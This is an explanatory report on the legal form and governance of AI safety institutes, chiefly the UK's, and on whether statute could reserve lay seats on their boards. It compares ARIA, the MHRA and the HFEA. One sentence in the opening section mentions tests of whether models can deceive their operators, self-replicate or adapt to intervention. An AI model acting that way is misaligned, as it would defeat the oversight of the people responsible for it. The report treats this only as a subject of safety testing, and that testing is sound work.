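# The legal form of AI safety institutes and whether it leaves room for lay board members

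## What AI safety institutes do, and what boards and lay members are

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023, the month of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and Japan set up its own the following February. The British institute took over the researchers and chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had started earlier in 2023. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

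Some British regulators, including some in health care, reserve places on their boards for members of the public. The institutes have no such board, partly because their legal form makes them units of a larger organisation that someone else already directs.

### Testing, research and advice

The UK institute mainly tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It tests them before release, if the developer hands them over early, and again afterwards. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers.

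*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out what the testers look for. They check whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, whether it manipulates people or produces biased answers, and whether its safeguards hold when a determined attacker tries to break them. They also test for loss of control by checking whether a model can deceive the people operating it, copy itself without help or adapt when somebody tries to intervene.

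The AI Security Institute runs a research programme alongside its tests and reports more than 100 technical staff on its website. One of its studies compared the hacking skills of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. Two recent open models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

The results go to ministers, other governments and the public. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) described the institute working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The AI Security Institute (2026) also wrote a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and it appeared on the government's website the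 next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said at the time that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

Unlike a typical regulator, the UK institute cannot license a product, fine its maker or forbid its sale. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions about release. Its evaluations would have no pass mark, and it would not declare any system safe. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the American and Japanese institutes also lacked regulatory powers. They contrasted all three with the European Union's AI Office, which both tests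 models and enforces a law.

The UK institute cannot require developers to give it access to a model. It depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and changing that would take legislation. A bill to make evaluation compulsory has been under discussion for some time, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) records that no such bill had passed by early 2026. The weakness showed in autumn 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. In October the British AI minister told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but no British official had the power to order this.

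### Governing boards and advisory boards

A governing board is a group of people who jointly direct an organisation and are accountable for what it does. An advisory board gives advice that the organisation's head, or the minister, can ignore. The UK institute has had an advisory board since it opened, because the taskforce's External Advisory Board transferred to it along with the staff.

A board governs if its view prevails when it disagrees with the chief executive. If the chief executive can proceed anyway, the board is advisory, whatever its title and however eminent its members.

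### Four people who might sit on one

A lay member is someone chosen from outside the profession and industry concerned to bring a public view. A reserved seat is one that the rules say must go to a lay member. British law on health regulators defines lay members mostly by exclusion, as people who have never been on the profession's register and do not hold the qualifications needed to join it.

Lay members of a governing board are full members. In *The Role of Council Members*, Bracken (2002) explained this to the council of a British health regulator after some members had asked how to balance lay and professional interests. Under the law, Bracken wrote, lay and professional members had the same role, and all were expected to take part in the council's work.

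People can easily mistake other outsiders on public boards for lay members. Suppose an AI safety institute's board included four people from outside government.

Anita Rao studies the security of machine-learning systems at a university. She works for no AI company and speaks only for herself, but she belongs to the AI profession, and the minister picked her for her knowledge of AI. That makes her an independent expert. The Cabinet Office's 2016 guide for departments, *Classification Of Public Bodies*, describes members like her as specialists from outside the civil service who advise in a personal capacity.

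Graham Pell, a former finance director of a chain of garden centres, is a business non-executive, though he looks like a lay member because he knows nothing about AI. His job is to ask whether the institute is well run and its finances are in order. According to the Cabinet Office's 2018 guide *Executive Agencies*, non-executives exist to give the chief executive independent, expert advice and challenge on performance and management. The non-executive who chairs the audit committee should know about auditing.

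Joanne Teale represents an interest group. She works for a trade union of illustrators, which nominated her. She speaks for its members, and the union will replace her if she changes jobs. The Cabinet Office puts people like her in a separate category, the stakeholder working group, where most members represent organisations. Some public bodies have made much more use of such representatives. The General Teaching Council for England, which regulated teachers until 2012, consisted of 64 elected members representing teachers, unions and related organisations, according to *How to abolish a public body* (Dalton, Amos and Gill, 2023).

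Maureen Fisk, a school bus driver in Grimsby, is the lay member of the institute's board. She has never worked in AI, doesn't represent an organisation, and isn't expected to audit the accounts. She asks how the institute's choices would look to the people they affect, and she has the same vote as every other member.

The lines between the four are less firm than this suggests. If a lay member is defined only as someone outside the profession, Graham Pell could take Maureen Fisk's seat, since he has never belonged to it either. A minister who wanted a quiet board might well prefer him. AI researchers also have no professional register, so anyone drafting a law to create lay seats at an institute would have to decide who counts as lay. They would need a rule for cases such as a former salesperson at an AI company or a teacher who owns shares in one.

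*Whose voices?*, a study of public involvement in planning health services, describes a "Catch-22" that earlier researchers had identified. Lay people have to be ordinary to represent their community, but ordinary people struggle to be effective among professionals. Those who pick up the necessary skills can turn into quasi-professionals who side with the managers, though the study notes that the same skills can also help lay people contribute more. Both effects would presumably be strong at a body whose papers concern biological weapons and the inner workings of neural networks.

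### The ladder of British legal forms

Whether any of these people could govern an institute depends first on what sort of body it is. The Cabinet Office sorts British public bodies into several legal forms by how much freedom from ministers they need to do their work. Its guides are old, but the government's current guidance page, *Public bodies*, keeps the same categories and still refers departments to the guides. Three of these forms matter for AI safety institutes.

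The UK institute is **a unit of a department**, the least independent legal form. A minister can set up such a unit without legislation, and it has no legal existence apart from the department. The minister or a senior official appoints its head and any board, and the minister answers to Parliament for everything it does. A minister can also close the unit without legislation, and the Prime Minister can move it. Changes announced in July 2026 moved the UK institute from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, although its website still gives the old address. Under the Cabinet Office's guide, such units are generally expected to last less than three years. The UK institute passed that age in November 2026.

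**An executive agency** is legally part of a government department but is a distinct business unit with its own chief executive and accounts. It usually delivers a practical service, as the Met Office does by forecasting the weather. The minister appoints the chief executive under civil service recruitment rules and answers to Parliament for the agency, though the chief executive answers to Parliament directly for its spending. The minister needs the agreement of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office to close the agency. Parliament receives a written statement but does not vote on the closure.

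Agencies often have a board. A small agency, or one that works closely with its department, needs only a board of its own executives. A larger one has a management board with outside members and a chair whom the minister appoints. Under the Cabinet Office's guide, the chief executive makes the final decisions, even if the board disagrees. The chair's role is to see that the board gives good advice and constructive challenge, not to lead the agency. So even a seat on an agency's management board is closer to an advisory role than a governing one.

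**A body with its own Act** is the highest of the three levels. It is usually a non-departmental public body, which is legally separate from any department, such as the Environment Agency. Ministers normally appoint the chair and the other non-executives. The board generally chooses the chief executive after consulting ministers, and it can have the final say on decisions. A minister still answers to Parliament for the body but is less closely involved, setting its strategic framework and leaving others to run it. Some bodies with their own Acts are instead non-ministerial departments, which are staffed by civil servants and have no minister of their own.

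The rungs differ most sharply in who can abolish the body, as two cases described by Dalton and colleagues show. Public Health England, which was at the centre of the response to the Covid pandemic, was an executive agency, so closing it did not need a bill. Dominic Cummings, then the Prime Minister's adviser, complained in a leaked email that he had repeatedly been told it did. The health secretary announced the closure in August 2020. The Hearing Aid Council, which had a budget of £1.3 million a year, regulated people who sell hearing aids. Because an Act had created it, only another Act could end it, and nobody in government thought it important enough for a bill of its own. Its staff, who wanted to hand its work to a larger regulator, eventually got two sections into a health bill already going through Parliament. The abolition took five years.

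Ministers can still abolish a body that has its own Act, but doing so takes longer and involves a public argument. They abolished the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of local councils and also had its own Act, but three years passed between the announcement and the first reading of the bill.

The foreign institutes fit this ladder only roughly. The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce, so its nearest British equivalent is a unit on the lowest rung. The Japanese institute is only a unit of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public corporation that is legally separate from its ministry and so resembles a British body with its own Act.

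Proposals in both Britain and the United States would now put AI safety institutes on a statutory footing, meaning that an Act would establish an institute in law or set out its duties or powers. If one of these proposals passed, would the institute have a board with lay seats?

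## Statute, board and lay seat as three separate choices

An Act of Parliament need not give an institute a board, and a board need not have lay seats. A minister can also set up a board without asking Parliament. British governments have combined statute, board and lay seats in different ways at bodies outside AI safety.

### A board without an Act

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines, medical devices and blood products in the UK. It can stop a company from selling a drug, which is far more power than any AI safety institute has over a model. Yet it is an executive agency with no Act of its own. The functions it performs belong in law to the health secretary, under a framework agreement from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC, 2024).

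Legislators can give a task a basis in statute without creating a body to do it. They assign the task to a minister, who then chooses an organisation to do the work. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012, for example, give certain functions to a "licensing authority", which means the health ministers or agency officials acting for them. A law on AI testing could similarly require developers to submit their models to the Secretary of State. The UK institute would go on testing them, with stronger powers but the same legal form.

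The MHRA does have a board. *Agency Board Terms of Reference* (McGurry, 2025) gives it a non-executive chair, up to eight non-executive directors, and an equal number of the agency's own executives. The board approves the corporate plan and decides how much risk the agency should accept. It meets at least six times a year. People can watch its public meetings online and ask questions if there is time.

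But this is an advisory board, like those of other executive agencies, and DHSC's agreement calls it one. It takes no part in decisions about particular medicines or devices. The chief executive has the final say, though DHSC expects them to follow the board's advice. A chief executive who rejects a plan as improper, wasteful or unworkable has to explain why in writing to the chair and the department's most senior official, with a copy to the Treasury. The board cannot itself overrule the chief executive, but the minister can side with the board and order the chief executive to go ahead.

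None of the seats is a lay seat. The non-executives must not represent any customer, sector or stakeholder, which would exclude Joanne Teale, the illustrators' union nominee imagined earlier. Ministers choose them for their skills and experience. Under the agreement, appointments should also reflect the diversity of society, but ministers need not appoint someone like Maureen Fisk, the school bus driver.

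A minister could appoint her anyway without changing the framework agreement, but her position would not be very secure. Under the board's terms of reference, the health secretary can end an appointment for any reason with three months' notice. The framework agreement mentions only misbehaviour or failure to carry out duties as grounds for ending one. She would struggle to rely on that wording, because the agreement states that it conveys no legal powers or responsibilities.

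### An Act and a board, but no lay seats

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds scientific research that is likely to fail but could bring large benefits. Parliament created it through the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* as a body corporate, an organisation with its own legal existence. Under Schedule 1, ARIA consists of its executive and non-executive members. They form a governing board that is legally the organisation itself, and staff exercise the functions the board delegates to them.

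The executive members are the chief executive, the chief finance officer and two to five others. The non-executives, who must be in the majority, are a chair, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and anyone else the minister appoints. The smallest permitted executive team is four, which requires at least five non-executives, so the minister must appoint at least three people besides the chair and the scientific adviser.

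The Act doesn't specify who those three should be, so they could all be lay members or all venture capitalists. Parliament did reserve one seat, but for the scientific adviser, who already works for the government.

The law on UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public funder of research, is less strict. Under *Schedule 9 United Kingdom Research and Innovation*, the minister appoints a chair, two senior executives and between nine and twelve other members, and must "have regard to the desirability" of the members having certain kinds of experience between them. If a bill for an AI safety institute used the same wording about a public perspective, the minister would have to consider including members with that perspective but could then appoint none.

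ARIA's Act also leaves the minister with a good deal of control. The minister can remove any non-executive except the scientific adviser for long absence, for unfitness, or on "such other grounds as the Secretary of State considers appropriate". The minister can also give ARIA binding directions in the interests of national security. Such directions might be rare at an agency that funds research, but a similar clause would cover much of the daily work of an institute that tests whether models can help people make weapons.

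### The ARIA chair's job at Anthropic

A dispute in September 2026 showed how different an outsider on a public board can be from a lay member. When Matt Clifford became ARIA's first chair, the government described him as a "talent investor and entrepreneur", in a notice repeated in Saxbam's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*. Clifford had also been the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

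On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he planned to take a job at Anthropic, a developer whose models the UK institute tests. They decided he could remain chair of ARIA if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company and did not use what he learned at ARIA to help it. McDonald (2026), the science minister, later told Parliament's science committee that the department's interim permanent secretary had agreed these terms in August.

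The job became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), described the post as a "global lobbying role". She wrote that keeping both positions created "a clear conflict of interest" because ARIA invests public money in research, much of which involves AI. She also asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage by recusal from particular decisions.

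Clifford decided to step down on 6 September, but Onwurah said that "questions remain" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). MPs wanted to know how anyone had cleared the conflict (Stan, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, 2026).

McDonald replied on 18 September that he had agreed to let Clifford stay until 6 November, under a longer list of conditions, while the department began looking for a successor. The conditions barred ARIA and Anthropic from agreeing any partnerships during that time and required ARIA to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. McDonald had also asked officials to look at how to strengthen the process. He did not say what conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

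ARIA's Act does not bar its chair from working for a company in a field that ARIA funds. It lets the minister make regulations on conflicts of interest, and otherwise leaves the matter to the board and the department. Clifford met the Act's requirements for the seat because the minister had appointed him and he was not on ARIA's staff. He was an outsider to government but close enough to the AI industry for a leading company to hire him.

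An agency that backs ambitious technology benefits from a chair who knows founders and investors. Most such people will have interests to declare, but there is still a reasonable case for appointing them. That case is weaker for a testing institute. The companies most likely to hire its chair are the ones whose models it tests, and a chair who stepped aside from every decision affecting them would have little to do.

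### An Act that limits the number of insiders

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) regulates fertility clinics and research on human embryos. It has its own statute, a governing board and seats reserved for outsiders. HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) describe it as an executive non-departmental public body, which puts it on the top rung of the British ladder. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, it consists of a chairman, a deputy chairman and as many other members as the minister appoints.

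The rules on membership are in a schedule to the Act, *Schedule 1 The Authority*. The word "lay" does not appear there. Parliament listed the insiders instead, and then limited how many of them could sit on the board. A person counts as an insider who is or has been:

- (a) a registered medical practitioner;
- (b) somebody concerned with keeping or using eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body;
- (c) somebody directly concerned with commissioning or funding research of that kind, or who took an active part in a decision to do so.

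No insider can be chairman or deputy chairman. The minister must ensure that "at least one-third but fewer than half of the other members" are insiders. At least one member must be a doctor, and at least one must have practical experience of the work.

The schedule is stricter than ARIA's Act in a case like Clifford's, because a chairman who becomes disqualified from appointment stops being chairman. An HFEA chairman who went to work with embryos at a fertility clinic would therefore lose the post, whatever safeguards officials had in mind. A matching rule about AI companies in ARIA's Act would have left nothing to negotiate in August.

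An ordinary lay member who took the same job could keep their seat but would then count as an insider. If that brought insiders up to half the board, the minister would have to rebalance it.

The HFEA also has a firmer rule on recusal. A member with an interest in a licence must disclose that interest and take no part in the decision, unless the Authority has provided otherwise. If the member takes part anyway, the decision has no effect.

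### The same rule on a twelve-member board

If Parliament gave an AI safety institute a board of twelve and copied the HFEA's rule, the drafters would have no professional register to rely on. They might define an insider as anyone who has worked as an AI researcher, helped to build or sell frontier models, or funded either kind of work.

The chair and deputy chair would both have to be outsiders, which leaves ten other members. At least a third of those ten, but fewer than half, would have to be insiders, so the minister would have to appoint exactly four. The other six would be outsiders, and with the chair and deputy chair that makes **eight lay places out of twelve**.

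More generally, on a board of *n* people, the number of insiders *k* must satisfy

(*n* − 2)/3 ≤ *k* < (*n* − 2)/2.

The number of lay places is *n* − *k*, which is always more than half the board. On a board of fifteen, the minister could choose five or six insiders, leaving ten or nine lay places. The rule fails on very small boards. A board of six, for example, has four ordinary members, and the minister would have to choose more than one insider but fewer than two, which is impossible.

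The HFEA's rule reliably prevents the profession from controlling the board, but does much less to ensure that ordinary members of the public sit on it. Of the four imagined candidates, only Anita Rao, the university researcher, would count as an insider. A minister could therefore comply by filling eight of the twelve seats with former finance directors like Graham Pell and appointing no school bus drivers. A drafter who wanted ordinary members of the public on the board would have to describe who should have the seats as well as who should not.

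A lay majority also has less influence if the main decisions are made outside the full board. The HFEA has delegated licensing functions and runs both a Licence Committee and an Executive Licensing Panel, so the balance of the full board alone does not show who decides on a given clinic.

### The official tests for a new arm's-length body

Before Parliament sees a bill to create an arm's-length body, a department has to win the argument inside government. The rules are in the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies*. They cover executive agencies as well as bodies with their own Acts. The department has to prepare a fully costed business case and get approval from Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury before it announces anything. It must also show that the function meets at least one of three tests:

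1. The function is technical and needs outside expertise.
2. It needs absolute political impartiality, and the public needs to be able to see that impartiality.
3. Somebody has to carry it out independently of ministers in order to establish facts or figures with integrity.

The UK institute could probably pass. Testing frontier models is technical work that relies on specialists, and there is a good argument that findings about a model's dangers should not depend on ministers' preferences.

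Passing a test is only a minimum requirement, because government policy is to create new bodies as a last resort. Departments must first consider leaving things as they are, doing the work in-house, giving it to an existing body or setting up a temporary one. The UK institute already does its work in-house, so officials would have to explain why that was no longer good enough.

According to the Treasury's rules on public money, which the guidance quotes, a need for independence does not determine the legal form of an arm's-length body (ALB): "Independence is achieved by specifying how the ALB is to operate." A sceptical Treasury official could therefore respond to calls for a more independent institute by suggesting that the government publish better rules for the existing unit and leave it where it is.

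None of the tests covers whether the public should have a say. A department could pass all three with a plan for a board of only computer scientists, and the expertise test would, if anything, favour such a board. Ministers, or Parliament while it considers a bill, would have to make the case for lay seats separately.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the tests in *When should public bodies exist* (2023). It considered them narrow and called the guidance "poorly calibrated to the needs and complexity of the modern state". The tests had not changed since 2010, but they still mattered because both new and existing bodies had to satisfy at least one.

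The official position has become stricter since then. In April 2025 the Cabinet Office announced a review of every arm's-length body, and planned to close, merge or move into a department any whose existence could not be justified. Local Government Lawyer's *Government to review every quango "to see if its existence is justified"* reported that bodies with large policy functions were likely candidates for a return to their departments. *Non-departmental Public Bodies* (Gould, 2025), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, said the review would also assess proposals for new bodies. *Arms Length Bodies* (Turley, 2026), another minister's answer, confirmed in March 2026 that the approvals process had not changed and that new bodies were still a last resort.

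Ministers who want a new body can often get one. Turley had told Parliament a month earlier that the government had announced ten since July 2024. By November 2026, *The blob* (Evans, 2026) put the number created in two years at fifteen.

If the UK institute did become an arm's-length body, ministers would choose its form. As a rough guide under the Treasury's rules, the closer a body's work is to the centre of government, the more likely it is to be an executive agency. The institute now sits in the Cabinet Office, about as close to the centre as possible, which suggests it would become an agency with an advisory board like the MHRA's.

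### What an Act adds to a minister's decision

Ministers can do a great deal without Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out the July 2026 reorganisation that moved the UK institute. According to Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, the reorganisation also included a new OneGov Delivery Agency to run services such as civil service recruitment, pensions and security vetting at arm's length.

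A minister could use the same freedom to turn the UK institute into an executive agency with a board that met in public. The minister could reserve two of the board's seats for lay members in the agency's framework document, though the board would be advisory. The minister could create these seats without waiting for parliamentary time, but a later minister could abolish them just as quickly.

Permanence is the most familiar reason for preferring an Act. A current example is NHS England, which oversees the health service in England and is much larger than the Hearing Aid Council. The government announced in March 2025 that it would abolish NHS England, but it needed a bill to do so. DHSC's assessment of the bill's effects, *Health Bill* (2026), did not appear until May 2026, and the bill was still on its way back to the House of Commons in September. By then Britain had a new Prime Minister,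 and the think tank had published a commentary titled *Will Yvette Cooper and Andy Burnham still abolish NHS England?* (2026). Such a delay gives opponents time to organise and ministers time to change their minds.

How much permanence an Act provides depends on its drafting. Under section 8 of ARIA's Act, the minister can dissolve the agency by regulations, without a new Act, but not until 2032, ten years after the Act became law. The minister must first consult ARIA, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. A government nervous about creating a permanent AI institute could find a similar provision a useful compromise.

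A lay seat is more likely to be lost when a body is reorganised than when it is abolished outright. The Institute for Government's *Public bodies reform* cites an official analysis of bodies that disappeared from the Cabinet Office's list between 2016 and 2019. The government had reclassified 143 of them, merged or replaced another 35, and closed only seven without a replacement. The work therefore usually continues, but it may do so under a different board. If only a framework document set the composition of the old board, the government can drop it without asking Parliament.

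Stand-alone advisory bodies have fared particularly badly, with their number falling by well over 90% between 1979 and 2020. The think tank says they are easier to abolish because they often have no permanent staff and are less likely to have legal duties. Many came back as expert committees inside departments, where a minister can change the membership at will.

Framework documents are public, as Acts are, so the case for an Act rests more on its legal force than on publishing the institute's duties. The MHRA's framework is on the government's website and in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, but the department and the agency can revise it between them with Treasury approval, and must review it at least every three years. ARIA's duties are set by an Act and can change only through legislation. It must produce an annual report, which the minister has to lay before Parliament, and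 the government's independent auditor must examine its accounts. An AI safety institute with similar duties could not quietly stop reporting on its work in a year when the results were embarrassing, although the Act would have to specify what the reports should cover.

An Act can also protect seats, but that doesn't necessarily protect the people in them. At the HFEA, the minister cannot reduce the share of outsiders below the limit without changing the law. But the minister appoints every member, for at most three years at a time, and can decline to reappoint anyone who has been difficult to work with. During a term, the schedule allows a member to be removed for missing meetings for six months without permission, or for being unable or unfit to do the job. ARIA's Act protects the non-executive majority in a similar way but lets the minister remove individual non-executives on almost any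 grounds. At the MHRA, no Act protects the seats or the people in them.

Fixing the membership in law can be risky because AI changes quickly. A definition of an insider that seemed sensible in 2027 might exclude the wrong people by 2030, and amending it could take years. Parliament can allow for this by letting ministers update the rules through regulations. ARIA's Act, for example, lets the minister transfer the scientific adviser's seat to the holder of another office. But a reserved seat gives less protection to the people it is meant for if a minister can easily redefine it.

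For lay membership, then, the paragraph on who sits on the board matters more than whether there is an Act. Without such a paragraph, lay members depend on the minister's goodwill, just as they would on a board that the minister had set up alone. Existing bodies and current proposals already cover most of the possible combinations:

| Body or proposal | Act of its own | Board | Reserved lay seats |
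|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | No | Advisory | None |
| US centre | No | None of its own | None |
| American bills to write the US centre into law | Yes, if passed | None | None |
| MHRA | No | Advisory, with executives and non-executives | None |
| ARIA | Yes | Governing | None; one seat is for the Government Chief Scientific Adviser |
| HFEA | Yes | Governing | Chair, deputy chair and more than half of the other members must be outsiders |

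## The UK institute: a chair and an advisory board inside a department

Since 2023 the UK institute has changed its name, narrowed its remit and moved to another department. Ministers made these changes without needing an Act of Parliament. The institute has had a chair and an advisory board the whole time, but the government has published almost nothing about what either does.

### From taskforce to institute

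In April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the technology secretary announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, became its chair in June. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, described the taskforce as a government start-up that aimed to build the first team in any G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.

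Turning the taskforce into an institute required only a policy paper. "As of today, the Taskforce will become the AI Safety Institute," the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote in November 2023. The minister presented the paper to Parliament, but Parliament had nothing to vote on. The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, stayed with the department's policy teams. The department called the institute "a new institution established for the long-term", though it had no more legal protection than the taskforce.

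Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, made the next change. He announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 and told Parliament ten days later, in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute". He said the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and effects on democracy among the subjects of the institute's early tests.

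On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He had also set up a new team inside it to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. He wrote that the changes brought the government "into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but gave no evidence of what the public expected.

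Unlike a minister dealing with ARIA, Kyle had no governing board to persuade. He may well have consulted the institute's advisers first, but he did not need their agreement.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT almost at once. A minister in the House of Lords announced the changes in a written statement on 21 July, and the Cabinet Office published a fact sheet the next day. The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. According to Civil Service World, the changes were to take practical effect on the day of the statement where possible.

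Reorganisations of this kind sometimes involve legislation, though not a new Act. Many Acts give powers to a particular minister, and the King, on ministers' advice, can transfer those powers to another minister by Order in Council. Sunak created DSIT in February 2023, and the order for that reorganisation, the UK government's *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), came into force in May. The institute has no statutory powers of its own to transfer, so it could move as soon as the Prime Minister decided that it should.

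The speed of the break-up caused problems. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government called the break-up a mistake and pointed out, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, that the AI minister now had responsibilities in two departments instead of one united department behind him. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, quoted a consultant who had given up on getting any work done before September or October "while everyone shuffles the deckchairs". In early August Onwurah was still asking where DSIT's teams had gone. Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reported that she complained ministers had not confirmed the media reports.

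### The chain of command at the end of 2026

The institute now sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new office that combines No. 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and the country's most senior civil servant, leads the office. Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, gives it political leadership.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department and attends cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. Ball thought it unclear how much of the government's AI work Narayan would oversee day to day.

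The same office also houses a new AI Taskforce, which is separate from the taskforce of 2023. Patrick Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chairs it, and its main job is to use AI to improve public services and the economy. According to the UK government press release that launched it, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister, and the taskforce reports to Romeo and Narayan. The release mentions the institute's move separately and does not put the institute under the taskforce.

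| Person | Post | Since | Part in running the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Burnham | Prime Minister | July 2026 | Decides which department it belongs to |
| Kanishka Narayan | AI minister | July 2026 | Minister for AI policy; day-to-day role unclear |
| Henry de Zoete | Director | August 2026 | Leads on policy, national security and operations |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer | August 2026 | Senior executive; signs as a director alongside de Zoete |
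| Ian Hogarth | Chair | June 2023, first at the taskforce | No published powers |
| Jade Leung | Vice-chair | Named September 2026 | Gives strategic advice |

The founding paper promised a chief executive, but the institute has had directors instead. The titles of its top jobs changed during 2026. In June, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement, described two "equal co-leaders": a director and a chief research officer in charge of the science. In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported the appointments of a director and a chief strategy officer. By the end of November, the AI Security Institute was calling de Zoete and Burnikell its directors.

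Both men know the institute well. De Zoete was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the work to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He had also spent four years as a non-executive on the Cabinet Office's board. Burnikell, a career civil servant, was head of safety at the original taskforce, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, and later ran the institute's research unit as a deputy director.

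### Who appoints them

The director's job is a civil service post. According to the advertisement, recruitment followed the Civil Service Commission's principles, which require appointment on merit after fair and open competition. Candidates faced a panel interview. Oliver Ilott, the director general for emerging technology and AI, who had been the institute's first director, was the official responsible for the vacancy. The salary was between £100,000 and £162,500, and the department expected the successful candidate to stay for at least three years.

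Choosing a chair or vice-chair seems much less formal. Leung had been the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In September 2026 she gave up those full-time roles for personal reasons, and the government made her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) was issued jointly by the Cabinet Office, Burnham and Narayan. It mentions no competition, length of term or duties beyond strategic advice.

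An informal appointment is easier to defend when the post carries no power. The government wanted to keep the advice of someone who had helped build the institute, and an informal appointment let it do so without months of process. If the chair and vice-chair led a governing board, the same procedure would leave ministers free to pick the people meant to hold the institute to account.

### Budget, staff and accountability to Parliament

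In 2023 the government promised to keep funding the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's web page listed its funding as £66 million per financial year. The institute also has priority access to publicly funded computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It had about 200 staff in June 2026, according to the job advertisement.

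The permanent secretary of DSIT, the department's top official, is personally accountable to Parliament for its spending, according to a July 2026 statement on who is responsible for that spending (DSIT, 2026). Within the department, authority passes from the permanent secretary to directors general and then to directors. A non-departmental public body has its own accounting officer, usually the chief executive, who is formally responsible to Parliament for its funds. The institute's director does not answer to Parliament for the institute's money in that way.

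DSIT published that statement a week before Burnham abolished the department. The Cabinet Office's accounting officer has presumably become responsible for the institute's budget, since the same principle applies in every department.

A separate legal form would not by itself secure the institute's funding. Non-departmental public bodies also depend on grants from their departments, as DSIT's statement notes, and a minister may still be able to cut such a body's budget even if abolishing it would require an Act of Parliament. A separate legal form would, however, give Parliament a named person to question about the institute's accounts.

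In July 2026, the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute's staff as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, later wrote to de Zoete to complain that nobody had confirmed the request until September (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote in the letter, which he copied to Narayan.

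The delay was partly excusable, because the institute had changed director and department while the request was waiting and was also dealing with a test that had gone wrong in July. But Byrne could only ask for a better date and copy in the minister, because the institute had no statutory duty he could cite, comparable to ARIA's duty to produce an annual report for Parliament.

### What the chair and the advisory board can decide

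The clearest official description of the advisory board's role is a clause in the founding paper: the taskforce's External Advisory Board "will now advise the AI Safety Institute". The government does not appear to have published the board's terms of reference, minutes of its meetings or a full list of its current members, so outsiders cannot tell how often it meets, who sets its agenda or whether the directors must explain themselves when they reject its advice. The public can find out far more about the MHRA's advisory board.

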